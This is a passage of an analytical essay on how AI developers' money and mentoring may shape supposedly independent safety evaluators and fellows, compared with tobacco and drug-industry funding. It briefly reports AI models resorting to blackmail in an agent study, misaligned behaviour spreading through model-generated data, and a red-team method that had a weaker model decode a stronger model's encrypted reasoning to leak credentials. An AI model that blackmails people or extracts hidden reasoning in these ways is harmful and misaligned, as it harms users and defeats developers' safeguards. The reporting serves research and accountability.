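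Few organisations describe their self-censorship so frankly, and this one had no grant from the companies to lose. The omitted claims may matter little, since careful researchers leave out what they can't defend. Avoiding comparisons matters more, because a regulator or a customer would particularly want to know which company was doing worst. A reader commented under the report's summary that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

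In October 2026 a METR team gained even closer access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what the team's six members publish. It can still make METR redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can now learn much more about Anthropic and has more to lose if the company ends the arrangement.

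Gyges had objected to the plan a month earlier for this reason. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that Anthropic can throw out METR, which a bank can't do to its supervisor.

### Evaluators that developers pay

Anthropic wrote in its update that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A month earlier, it had hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and it is paying for the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but that neither exists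 yet.

Accenture as a whole doesn't depend on this contract. Even if it received Anthropic's entire $1 billion in fees, that would be about $200 million a year, well under 1% of its roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. But an evaluator's independence depends on what its decision-makers stand to lose, and this contract could be most of the business of the partner who runs the evaluation team.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out another compromise. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, believes evaluators should be fairly paid. It charges developers market rates but refuses fees that depend on the result, and it takes no other grants from them. An evaluator on a fixed fee earns nothing extra for a favourable finding on the current job, but it can still hope to be hired for the next one.

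### Donors whose wealth comes from a developer

METR's ban on employees' donations reflects a concern that donations from employees may further some of their employer's interests. This concern has become pressing because Anthropic's staff are likely to have so much to give. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the company's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to donate 80% of their wealth. They did not name recipients, but several have long-standing ties to the philanthropists who fund AI safety.

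The essay argues that this money can have an effect without anyone directing it. People who work together, own the same shares and think alike about AI will tend to support organisations whose work is compatible with Anthropic continuing as it is. A group that wants the company to stop building models will get less money, even if nobody decides to punish it.

The financial part of this argument depends on whether staff have sold their shares. An employee who still holds $5 million in shares loses money if a safety scandal lowers the price. Once she has sold them and put the proceeds into a charitable account, her donations no longer depend on the price. A charity's reason to want the company to do well is therefore strongest while the staff it expects gifts from still hold their shares, which for many means before the company's stock market listing.

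After the sale, donors' beliefs and their loyalty to Anthropic can still affect where the money goes, mostly by leading them to choose grantees who already agree with them. But Anthropic employs thousands of people, who don't all agree with its management, and some may give to its critics. A charity with 500 such donors, rather than one, can also risk offending a few of them.

Coefficient Giving is much closer to being that single donor for some organisations. Epoch AI, which makes the FrontierMath benchmark, lists five grants from it between March 2025 and October 2026, totalling $34.6 million. The most recent was for $22.7 million. Epoch AI therefore has good reason to care what Coefficient Giving thinks of its work.

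Critics say that Coefficient Giving is too close to Anthropic. Gyges points out that its main funders are investors in Anthropic, and that its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. According to Gyges, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a research institute. He suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits that he can't prove it.

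There are several replies to this concern. Karnofsky no longer runs Coefficient Giving, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, though a critical essay, found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had influenced the philanthropy's grants. Most of the philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, rather than from Anthropic. Coefficient Giving has also called for more funders to enter the field, which a funder that wanted control would be unlikely to do. METR has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts and the British government's AI Security Institute.

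These replies make it less likely that Anthropic controls the money, but the social ties remain. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Staff may find it harder to write a damning report about a friend's employer than about a donor.

Some figures in this dispute are unreliable. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that Coefficient Giving supplies 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety, based on $336 million in grants since 2017. Later the essay gives the same $336 million as Coefficient Giving's spending on all causes since 2011, so at least one of these descriptions is wrong.

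The essay also reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, and treats the drop as a sign of how fragile such organisations are. But American charities often record a multi-year grant in the year the funder promises it, so revenue can fall sharply the next year even if no funder has cut support.

Other critics think Anthropic's allies fund too much alarm about AI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, September 2026) reported that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. This accusation is compatible with Gyges's, because a group can warn loudly about AI in general and still go easy on one company. Checking whether a group does this would require comparing how it treats Anthropic with how it treats OpenAI or Google over similar failings.

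SaferAI, a non-profit that scores developers' safety practices, shows how hard that comparison is. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, and its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. But SaferAI has also cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may rank first because SaferAI favours it or because its competitors' safety practices are worse.

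### What happened to the critics

METR has criticised Anthropic without losing its access. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion (METR, 2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the report. Five months later Anthropic invited METR's staff into its offices.

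METR was in a strong position, though. Anthropic had publicly promised outside scrutiny, and journalists would have noticed if it had dropped its best-known evaluator after a bad review. A university group with one grant and no public profile can't count on that protection. METR's criticism was also fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, because it faulted the argument for low risk but did not conclude that the risk was high.

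Common Sense Media is a second encouraging case, since it gave ChatGPT a poor rating and the OpenAI Foundation still funded its institute. But such cases are easier to find than cases where a funder did influence a grantee. A researcher who lost a grant after criticising a funder may not know why, and may prefer not to complain before applying elsewhere. If a researcher softened a paper and kept the grant, there is nothing to report.

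Renewal records would help, but the field may have too few grantees for them to settle the question. A study would need to follow about 93 critical grantees and 93 others through a renewal decision to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the renewal rate from 70% to 50%, as in the invented example. The Alignment Project made only 60 awards, so even a large penalty for criticism could go undetected in any one fund's records.

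Those records also wouldn't identify researchers who softened their papers, because these researchers would appear among the uncritical grantees whose funding continued. An anonymous survey, ideally run by someone other than the funder, could ask grantees whether they had dropped a finding, delayed a paper or changed its wording with the next application in mind.

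## Do company-mentored fellowships shape early-career researchers?

If industry money changes anyone's research, it probably changes that of early-career fellows. A professor who takes a developer's money already has a research programme and usually a salary, while a fellow may have neither. Anthropic accepts fellows with no doctorate, published papers or machine learning experience, and they spend four months working with a company employee who could later become their colleague.

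### The Anthropic Fellows Program

The programme began in early 2025 as a pilot. Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months, mainly mid-career engineers and scientists who wanted to move into safety research. They would work full time with Anthropic researchers but would not be employees. The company hoped each fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

Applications now go to Constellation, which recruits for Anthropic and runs the fellows' shared workspace in Berkeley. Applicants supply references and go through technical tests, interviews and a discussion of research. In its listing for the May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic described suitable applicants as people who wanted to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic".

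Anthropic's mentors then pitch project ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. Projects must fit the company's research priorities, which include scalable oversight, interpretability, security, the welfare of AI systems and "model organisms" (models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehavior). Fellows in the United States received $3,850 a week under that listing, plus money for computing. Fellows aim to produce a paper or other public output, and some then get a job offer.

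More than 200 people have taken part in the fellowship since early 2025, according to Anthropic. Over 65% have published work from it, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full time on safety at the company. Anthropic reported higher figures for the first cohort, with over 80% producing papers and over 40% joining the company. The fall in the share with papers may not mean much, because producing a paper is easier than publishing one and recent fellows have had less time to do either. The number of people hired has risen a great deal, from about six (40% of 15) if the first cohort had 15 fellows to about 70 (35% of 200), or somewhat fewer if the 200 include fellows who haven't finished.

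The programme has also spread beyond safety. In September 2026, the University of Southern California's engineering school advertised five tracks to its students (USC Viterbi, 2026): safety, security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and the performance of machine learning systems. Work on the last two can help safety, but companies also use it to make their models faster and more capable.

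### OpenAI's fellowship and MATS

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI prioritized topics including safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, privacy, agent oversight and severe misuse, and welcomed social scientists as well as engineers. It didn't explain in its announcement whether fellows bring their own projects or choose from their mentors' ideas. As of early December, the company does not appear to have named the fellows or their projects, so outsiders can't compare the fellows' research with OpenAI's own agenda.

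OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams. The Next Web asked whether outside fellows can replace in-house researchers. Without access to OpenAI's internal systems, they can't do much of what an in-house team does.

Employees of AI developers also mentor fellows in independent programmes. The best known is MATS, a charity that has trained 631 researchers since late 2021, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also from governments, universities and non-profits.

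| | Anthropic | OpenAI | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Nearly five months | 12 weeks, with a possible 6 to 12 months more |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend | $1,250 a week, plus meals and housing |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Credits | $2,000 a week |
| Mentors | Company staff | Company staff | Staff of many organisations, including developers |
| Published placement | Over 35% joined Anthropic | First cohort still at work | 75% work in alignment, transparency or security |

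MATS doesn't pay its mentors, so a developer can influence research there without giving the programme any money. Ryan Kidd of MATS called mentors the charity's "main client" in a comment on Laura Thomas-Walters's essay *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. Mentors decide which fellows to take, and MATS can't make them take anyone else.

Anthropic designed a take-home test for some applicants to MATS's summer 2026 cohort. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between the programme's general score and 87 applicants' results on this test. Anthropic may have been looking for somewhat different people than MATS was. But these applicants had already passed an earlier screening, which makes their general scores more alike and weakens any correlation.

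### Projects, methods, references and jobs

A fellowship with a company mentor could influence a researcher through the choice of project, the methods taught, the references and contacts it provides, and the prospect of a job. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others.

The influence on projects is the easiest to document, because the programmes describe it themselves. Anthropic's mentors supply the project ideas. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* tentatively lists 18 OpenAI employees as mentors for one group of fellows, most of whom will work on something that fits into their mentor's "ongoing research line". Some of the suggested projects are close to the product, such as a system that approves or refuses a coding agent's requests for wider permissions. Others are further from it, including conceptual work on the concentration of power. Google DeepMind and its partners excluded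 technical work on that subject from their multi-agent call.

University supervisors also steer students towards their own interests, and it isn't always clear whether a mentor's interests are personal or the employer's. Jan Leike and Collin Burns worked at OpenAI when it funded outside research on scalable oversight through the Fast Grants. Anthropic now lists both as potential mentors and scalable oversight as a topic, so they seem to have brought the subject with them. Unlike university supervisors, a company's mentors share an employer, so every pitch a fellow hears may leave out topics that could hurt the company.

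Nobody has measured what fellows would have studied without a company fellowship. Researchers could start by comparing the topics that companies offer with those available elsewhere. Garg classified the public project lists of MATS and three other programmes by theme in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, but did not include the companies' own fellowships. OpenAI would have to publish a list of its projects before anyone could add them.

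On methods, there is good evidence that fellows learn a lot from mentors but none that company mentors teach them something different. *MATS alumni impact analysis* reports a 2024 survey that 72 alumni answered, 46% of those invited. Nearly three-quarters rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and the most useful mentors included safety researchers at large AI companies. One respondent especially valued "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". This is part of a good apprenticeship, but it might also lead a newcomer to absorb a company's assumptions about which risks matter, without anyone intending it.

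References and contacts can matter even to a fellow who doesn't want to work for a developer. *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, a forum post, attributes this to a shortage of senior staff, because organisations that can't supervise many beginners prefer people a trusted colleague has already worked with. When MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, 32 of the 123 respondents mentioned skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

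Applications to MATS itself show the same preference. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that having a referee at an AI safety organisation predicted success with mentors better than having any other kind of referee. Mentors ranked only 4.4% of applicants who had a referee from an industry outside AI, compared with 9.2% of those without one. Some of that gap must reflect the applicants' experience. Still, a fellow whose main referee works at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with that person, wherever the fellow applies next.

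The prospect of a job is the most obvious incentive. Anthropic promises no offers but tells applicants that strong performance may show they would fit in at the company. A fellow who hopes to stay can see what the mentor finds exciting and may avoid a project that would make the company look careless. There is no direct evidence that fellows do this. No one appears to have published a survey asking them, and the hiring figures can't show whether they do.

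### Where the people and the topics go

The concern is that many such choices together could move talent and research topics towards the companies. Nina Panickssery's career shows how this process can reinforce itself. She worked at MATS in 2023 under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, then joined the company as a researcher. Anthropic now lists her as a potential mentor for new fellows. Marius Hobbhahn also worked under Hubinger but went on to found Apollo Research, which he says almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS.

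Defenders of these programmes can reply that fellows would otherwise have less computing power and no mentor. In the 2024 survey, 78% of MATS alumni said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines "possibly" with "probably" and relies on alumni's own guesses. The shortage of mentors is a better argument. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026 and finds the field short of senior mentors. If company employees stopped mentoring, many of their fellows would probably have no mentor rather than an independent one.

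Many fellows also work elsewhere afterwards. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS but not the companies' own programmes. About 80% still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. About 10% of MATS fellows start organisations of their own, according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*.

Clay estimated that about 4.5% had gone to leading AI companies in roles outside safety teams. This is reassuring for anyone who fears that safety fellowships mostly train people to build stronger models, though he made the estimate quickly and without formally defining safety work. It doesn't settle the worry about independence, because it leaves out everyone on a developer's safety team. MATS's surveys have the same gap. In 2024 only 1.4% of respondents said they worked on AI capabilities, but those on companies' safety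 teams generally described their work as alignment. When a reader asked what share of alumni had gone to the companies in any role, MATS replied that it was still researching this and would publish the answer separately.

Fellows have published findings that embarrass their sponsor. Anthropic's models, like its competitors', resorted to blackmail in the study of AI agents. Another group of Anthropic's fellows studied what happens when one model learns from another's output. They had a model with a preference for owls write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data carefully, but only when the two models had the same base model. This is awkward for any developer that trains new models on the output of its old ones.

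But both findings also support Anthropic's long-standing public argument that advanced AI is dangerous and needs careful developers. A fellow would have a harder time publishing evidence that one of the company's safeguards doesn't work, or that the company neglected a known problem.

The closest example comes from MATS. Developers often hide a model's step-by-step reasoning by sending it to the customer in encrypted form. In August 2026, MATS fellows and their coauthors showed that they could pass a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker, less guarded model from the same company, which would decode it and print it. The method worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers recovered 182 passwords or other credentials from 315,320 blocks of reasoning that users had left in public files. They told the companies before publishing. A programme that relies on developers'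 employees can therefore support work that exposes a specific fault in those developers' products. But MATS is independent of the companies, so its record is weak evidence about what a fellow paid by one of them could do.

### What a hiring rate can't show

The share of fellows a company hires doesn't show how many joined because of the fellowship. Suppose 100 fellows finish and 35 join the company. If 30 of them already wanted to work there and would have been hired within 18 months anyway, the fellowship led only five people to join. If only five would have been hired anyway, it led 30 to join. Anthropic looks for applicants who would be interested in a job there, so some of its high hiring rate must come from selection.

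General enthusiasm for the field causes the same problem at MATS. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this keen are the most likely to have ended up in alignment research without help. She checked 17 programmes, including Anthropic's and MATS, and none had published a comparison of its participants with the applicants it rejected.

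She proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be very similar. Her main outcome is whether they work full time on safety 18 months later. To detect steering, researchers would need to add other outcomes, such as whether members of each group go on to work for the sponsor, how many of their papers fall within its priorities, and whether they report faults in its models as readily as in other companies' models. The people who classify the papers shouldn't know who was a fellow. They should count only work that began after the fellowship, because the fellowship project fits the sponsor's priorities by design.

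If 35% of applicants just above the admission cutoff later worked for the sponsor and 20% of those just below it did, the fellowship would account for most or all of the difference. Rejection might account for part of it by discouraging people from applying to the company again. The study would need about 140 people on each side of the cutoff to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. Anthropic has had a little over 200 fellows, and most weren't borderline cases, so several programmes would have to pool their records.

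Researchers comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff would also have to choose the right cutoff. MATS (2026) reports that a language model graded about 2,200 applications for that year's summer cohort, and roughly the top 600 went to mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. The cutoff at 600 would be a poor choice because applicants who barely cleared it almost never got a place, so people just above and just below it were mostly rejected. The useful cutoff is the later one, between the 120 or so people who received offers and the 63 whom MATS put on its waiting list. Selection there is noisy, which makes the two groups easier to compare. In three earlier cohorts, what MATS knew from the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

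One commenter on the essay wanted to go further and have MATS choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd doubted that this would be worthwhile, because weaker fellows could waste scarce mentors' time and the programme's most important results can take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters replied that her own design avoids the first problem, since it uses decisions already made and doesn't force a fellow on any mentor. Another commenter, from a smaller programme, objected that the best few fellows matter most and are never near the admissions cutoff. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. The objection is stronger when the question is whether companies steer fellows' research. A top fellow whom a company's mentors court from the first week might change course more than a borderline fellow, or might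 have enough other offers to ignore them, and a comparison of applicants near the cutoff would not detect either effect.

Rejected applicants can also go on to other fellowships. In Clay's data, 21.5% of alumni had done at least one other fellowship. If someone just misses a place at Anthropic and then works at MATS under a mentor from OpenAI, that person and the accepted fellows they are compared with have all had a company mentor, so any influence the companies share won't show up in the result.

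MATS could avoid that problem by comparing fellows who narrowly won a place with a company mentor to fellows who narrowly missed one and worked with a mentor from a university, a government or a non-profit instead. Both groups would have had the same workspace, stipend and computing budget, so a later difference in topics or employers would be much easier to trace to the mentor. MATS already has the applicant rankings, and most of the later papers and jobs are public, but it would probably need applicants' consent to use their scores this way.

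## What did tobacco and drug company money do to research?

Nobody has run that kind of comparison in AI safety, so critics of company funding usually argue from medicine and public health, where researchers have measured the effects of industry money for decades. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, and drug trials are similar enough to compare in large numbers. How far the findings apply to AI is a matter of judgment.

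### The Council for Tobacco Research

In 1953 an influential paper linked smoking to cancer. The following January, seven cigarette companies and seven related businesses founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* (2024) reports that John Hill, who ran a public relations firm, had convinced the companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it. His firm ran the committee for its first few years. Science's *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (1996) quotes a memo in which the firm described the purpose of its work at that stage as "reassurance of the public".

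The Council's ordinary grants worked much like a government agency's. Harmon McAllister, its former scientific director, described them in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, his testimony for the tobacco companies when the US government sued them. A scientific advisory board of outside researchers rated applications, and the scientific director used the ratings to decide which to fund. Company representatives on the board of directors set the annual budget. McAllister knew of only one occasion when they had intervened in the choice of grants, in 1978, when they authorised the Council's lawyers to check that projects fell within its legal remit. For several years, lawyers who also represented one or more of the companies reviewed some applications as a result.

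By 1994 the Council had given more than $243 million to 1,038 researchers. Most of the grants had little obvious connection to smoking and paid for basic research, such as how cells regulate their genes and how certain genes cause cancer. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize and directed the NIH, used Council money to study cancer genes in the 1980s. Many grantees told *Science* that they felt no influence from the industry, and one member of the advisory board thought its reviews were as clean as any at the NIH.

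The industry could benefit without changing any of these researchers' results. In 1990 the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds wrote to a school principal whose pupils had sent it letters about the dangers of smoking. The company cited the Council's research as evidence of a sincere search for answers, and claimed that scientists still didn't know what caused the diseases associated with smoking. The Council's president named eminent grantees and their institutions in testimony to Congress in 1994. A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital concluded that the Council had exploited its grantees' reputations without interfering directly in their research, and the hospital barred its staff from taking the money.

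Grantees could also publish findings that hurt the industry. In 1979 the epidemiologist Gary Friedman reported in a leading medical journal that smokers had more heart disease than nonsmokers. The Council, which had funded the study, responded with a press release stressing that he had not suggested cause and effect. Friedman considered this inappropriate for a supposedly unbiased funder.

### The lawyers' special projects

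From 1966 the Council also paid for "special projects" that tobacco companies and their lawyers chose, bypassing its advisory board. Records given to Congress list 139 of these projects, which cost about $18 million, equal to 7% of the Council's ordinary grants up to 1994.

The special projects received little money but addressed the most sensitive questions. In 1992 a federal judge, H. Lee Sarokin, observed that they dealt directly with the hazards of smoking, while the ordinary grants generally did not. He concluded that the industry gave this work to lawyers because it thought attorney-client privilege would let it keep damaging results secret. Ernest Pepples, a lawyer at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, wrote in 1978 that special projects were partly a way to find scientists who might testify for the industry. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*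 (1995), based largely on documents from Brown & Williamson and its parent company, concluded that scientific merit played little role in the choice of projects. That description fits the special projects much better than the grants chosen by the advisory board.

The epidemiologist Theodor Sterling received $5.8 million, nearly a third of the special-project money. He reviewed the statistical evidence on lung cancer and second-hand smoke. He told Science that his work was entirely independent and that until recently he'd had "no idea" that lawyers were involved. If so, the industry's lawyers could use a researcher in their legal strategy without telling him.

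Three tobacco companies used a similar arrangement when they founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. From 1989 to 1993, according to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, the Center gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a scientific board, and 70% of these studied indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It gave another $4 million to projects chosen by tobacco executives, and almost two-thirds of these concerned second-hand smoke. The Center also funded a study that found good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking. Witnesses cited the study to several government agencies. A congressional subcommittee later found that data in it had been altered and fabricated.

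A respected review panel is therefore weak evidence about a company's whole research programme, because the company can fund its most sensitive work some other way. To judge an AI developer's influence, outsiders would also need to know about its consultancies, its contracts with expert witnesses and any research its lawyers commission. Nothing suggests that AI developers run anything like the special projects. But the public learned how the tobacco industry's projects worked mainly through leaks, congressional inquiries and lawsuits, so the lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be if developers published all their research contracts.

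In legal settlements in 1998, the companies agreed to dissolve both bodies. Two years later Philip Morris set up a research programme structured like the Center, and three of its six advisory board members had previous ties to the Center. In 2006 federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that tobacco companies had deceived the public for more than 50 years and had suppressed research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes that the ruling also banned American tobacco companies from recreating the dissolved bodies in form or function.

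### Reviews of passive smoking

*Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 review articles published in English between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors graded the quality of each article without knowing the study's hypotheses or who had written the article.

Of the 106 reviews Barnes and Bero examined, 39 (37%) concluded that passive smoking isn't harmful. Authors affiliated with the tobacco industry wrote 29 of those 39 (74%). After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, Barnes and Bero found that tobacco industry affiliation was the only factor associated with concluding that passive smoking isn't harmful (odds ratio 88.4, 95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

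An odds ratio compares odds, so a ratio of 88 does not mean the conclusion is 88 times as likely, although Bero later described the result in roughly those terms. Suppose an author without industry ties has a one in eight chance of finding no harm, or odds of 1 to 7. Multiplying those odds by 88.4 gives an author with ties a probability of about 93%. Even the bottom of the confidence interval would give 70%, so the association is very strong despite the small sample.

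The adjustment for quality is less convincing. The confidence interval for the effect of poor quality ran from below 0.1 to 67.5, so the study was too small to rule out a large effect. The study also couldn't show why affiliated authors reached different conclusions. Barnes and Bero counted authors as affiliated if they were known to have received industry funding or taken part in industry-sponsored activities. Some may have doubted the danger before the industry approached them, and Pepples's memo suggests that companies were looking for such scientists.

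Tobacco in Australia reports a similar, more recent finding from a 2017 review of tobacco papers in a toxicology journal. Of the papers with industry-affiliated authors, 76% drew conclusions that favoured the industry and none drew unfavourable ones. Some of those authors may have been company employees, so the figure is a poor guide to how outside grantees behave.

### Drug trials

Tobacco is an extreme case, because an honest account of the product would always have hurt sales. Drug companies are a closer match for AI developers, since many of their products work and safety research can help them. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has combined many of the comparisons between company-funded studies and others. Its review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues, covers 75 papers published up to early 2015. Those papers compared more than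 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

The table gives each result as a risk ratio. A value of 1.27 means that company-funded studies had that result 1.27 times as often as others.

| Result | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable findings on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
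| Favourable findings on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would. This difference is substantial but far smaller than the one Barnes and Bero found for passive smoking. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to show a difference in either direction.

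Ordinary measures of study quality didn't explain the gap. Company-funded trials were no worse at assigning patients to treatments at random, following them up or reporting the planned outcomes, and they were better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. A reader using a standard quality checklist would therefore have trusted the company-funded trials at least as much as the others.

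### How a sound trial can favour its sponsor

A company can improve its chances of a favourable result before the first patient enrols by choosing what to compare its drug with. Suppose a new painkiller and the usual dose of an old one each help 50% of patients, half the usual dose of the old drug helps 40%, and a placebo helps 30%. The company runs a trial with 200 patients in each of two groups. The table shows its chance of finding the new drug significantly better than each alternative, using the normal 5% threshold.

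| Comparator | Patients it helps | Chance that the new drug looks better |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 30% | 98% |
| Old drug, half dose | 40% | 52% |
| Old drug, usual dose | 50% | 2.5% |

All three trials could be honest, well run and given the top score for quality. But only the last would show whether doctors should switch patients from the old drug, and it is the one the company is least likely to win. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview which found that most company-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. A placebo is sometimes the right choice, for example when no treatment exists, so this finding alone doesn't show that the companies were avoiding fair comparisons.

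The choice of outcome can have a similar effect. A drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better than a placebo on any one measure. If researchers record ten unrelated measures and build the paper around the best one, the chance rises to 22%. They haven't invented the result, but a reader who hears about only that measure can't tell that there were nine others. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* also reports discrepancies between the protocols and the published papers of company-sponsored trials, citing work on internal documents about gabapentin, an epilepsy drug.

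Companies can also leave unfavourable trials unpublished, which is easier if a contract gives them control over the manuscript. If half of all trials were unfavourable and publication were the only difference, companies would have to withhold about 43% of their unfavourable trials to produce the risk ratio of 1.27. They could withhold far fewer and produce the same ratio if they also chose easier comparators and more flattering outcomes.

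The same choices exist in a test of an AI safeguard. A new defence against jailbreaks will look better compared with an unprotected model than with a competitor's best defence, and better if attackers have an hour than if they have a month. It may also block requests about weapons much more reliably than requests about fraud. A group funded by the developer could choose the most flattering test each time, report every number correctly and still give readers the wrong impression of how safe the product is.

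### Did the companies just back better drugs?

The main objection to the Cochrane result is that companies try to fund trials that are likely to succeed. A large trial is expensive, so a company tests a drug on fewer people first and usually drops it if the results are poor. A government agency may prefer to fund a trial when experts disagree about which treatment is better, and such trials should have more unfavourable results. Company-funded trials could then succeed more often even if all researchers behaved the same way.

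Lundh and colleagues concluded that company sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results. That is stronger than their data support, because the studies compared trials that different funders had chosen for different reasons, not trials assigned to sponsors at random. Nineteen further papers measured the size of a drug's effect, which might have helped, but their results varied too much for the reviewers to combine.

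The objection doesn't explain the last row of the Cochrane table as well. If a company simply picks better drugs, its studies should have better results, but their conclusions should match those results as often as anyone else's. The conclusions of company-funded studies agreed with the results 17% less often. Only six papers measured this and the confidence interval comes close to 1, so the figure may be wrong, but it suggests that some authors described their results too generously.

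A second Cochrane review found something similar in systematic reviews, which collect and assess the existing trials of a treatment. Two studies found no evidence that results differed when a review's authors had financial conflicts of interest. Seven found that authors with such conflicts reached conclusions favourable to the treatment about twice as often (risk ratio 1.98, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11). Two studies are too few to rule out a difference in results, but the pattern is still a good reason to check the abstract of a company-funded AI safety paper against its data.

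### Which questions companies paid for

These comparisons cover only studies that somebody chose to run. Alice Fabbri and colleagues looked at the earlier decision about what to study, searching for research on how companies influence scientific agendas in any field. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the 36 articles they found, which covered industries including tobacco, drugs, food, alcohol, chemicals and mining.

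Nineteen of the articles compared the topics of company-funded research with those of other research, and found that companies tended to favour questions about things they could sell. Medical companies funded work on drugs and devices. Food companies funded studies of single nutrients rather than whole diets, which helped them market products containing those nutrients. Much of this is unsurprising, because a drug company has good reason to study its drugs. This preference does harm mainly when nobody else funds research on the remaining questions.

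Better evidence of intent comes from seven articles that used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents showed companies trying to set research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, then spreading those agendas through conferences, committees and joint projects with outsiders. But such documents usually become public when a company is in serious trouble, so they may make this behavior look more common among ordinary companies than it is.

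The other ten articles reported researchers' accounts of their own experience. Researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Opinions differed on how much say companies should have over research topics. Those who took industry money tended to be more comfortable with companies having a say, though they may have held that view before they were funded.

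Fabbri also worked on a study of research funded by food companies. Only Coca-Cola and a research centre run by Mars, the chocolate maker, disclosed enough detail for the analysis. Over 40% of their projects were about physical activity, compared with about 10% on highly processed food. Outsiders could not tell whether other companies' programmes were more balanced or less.

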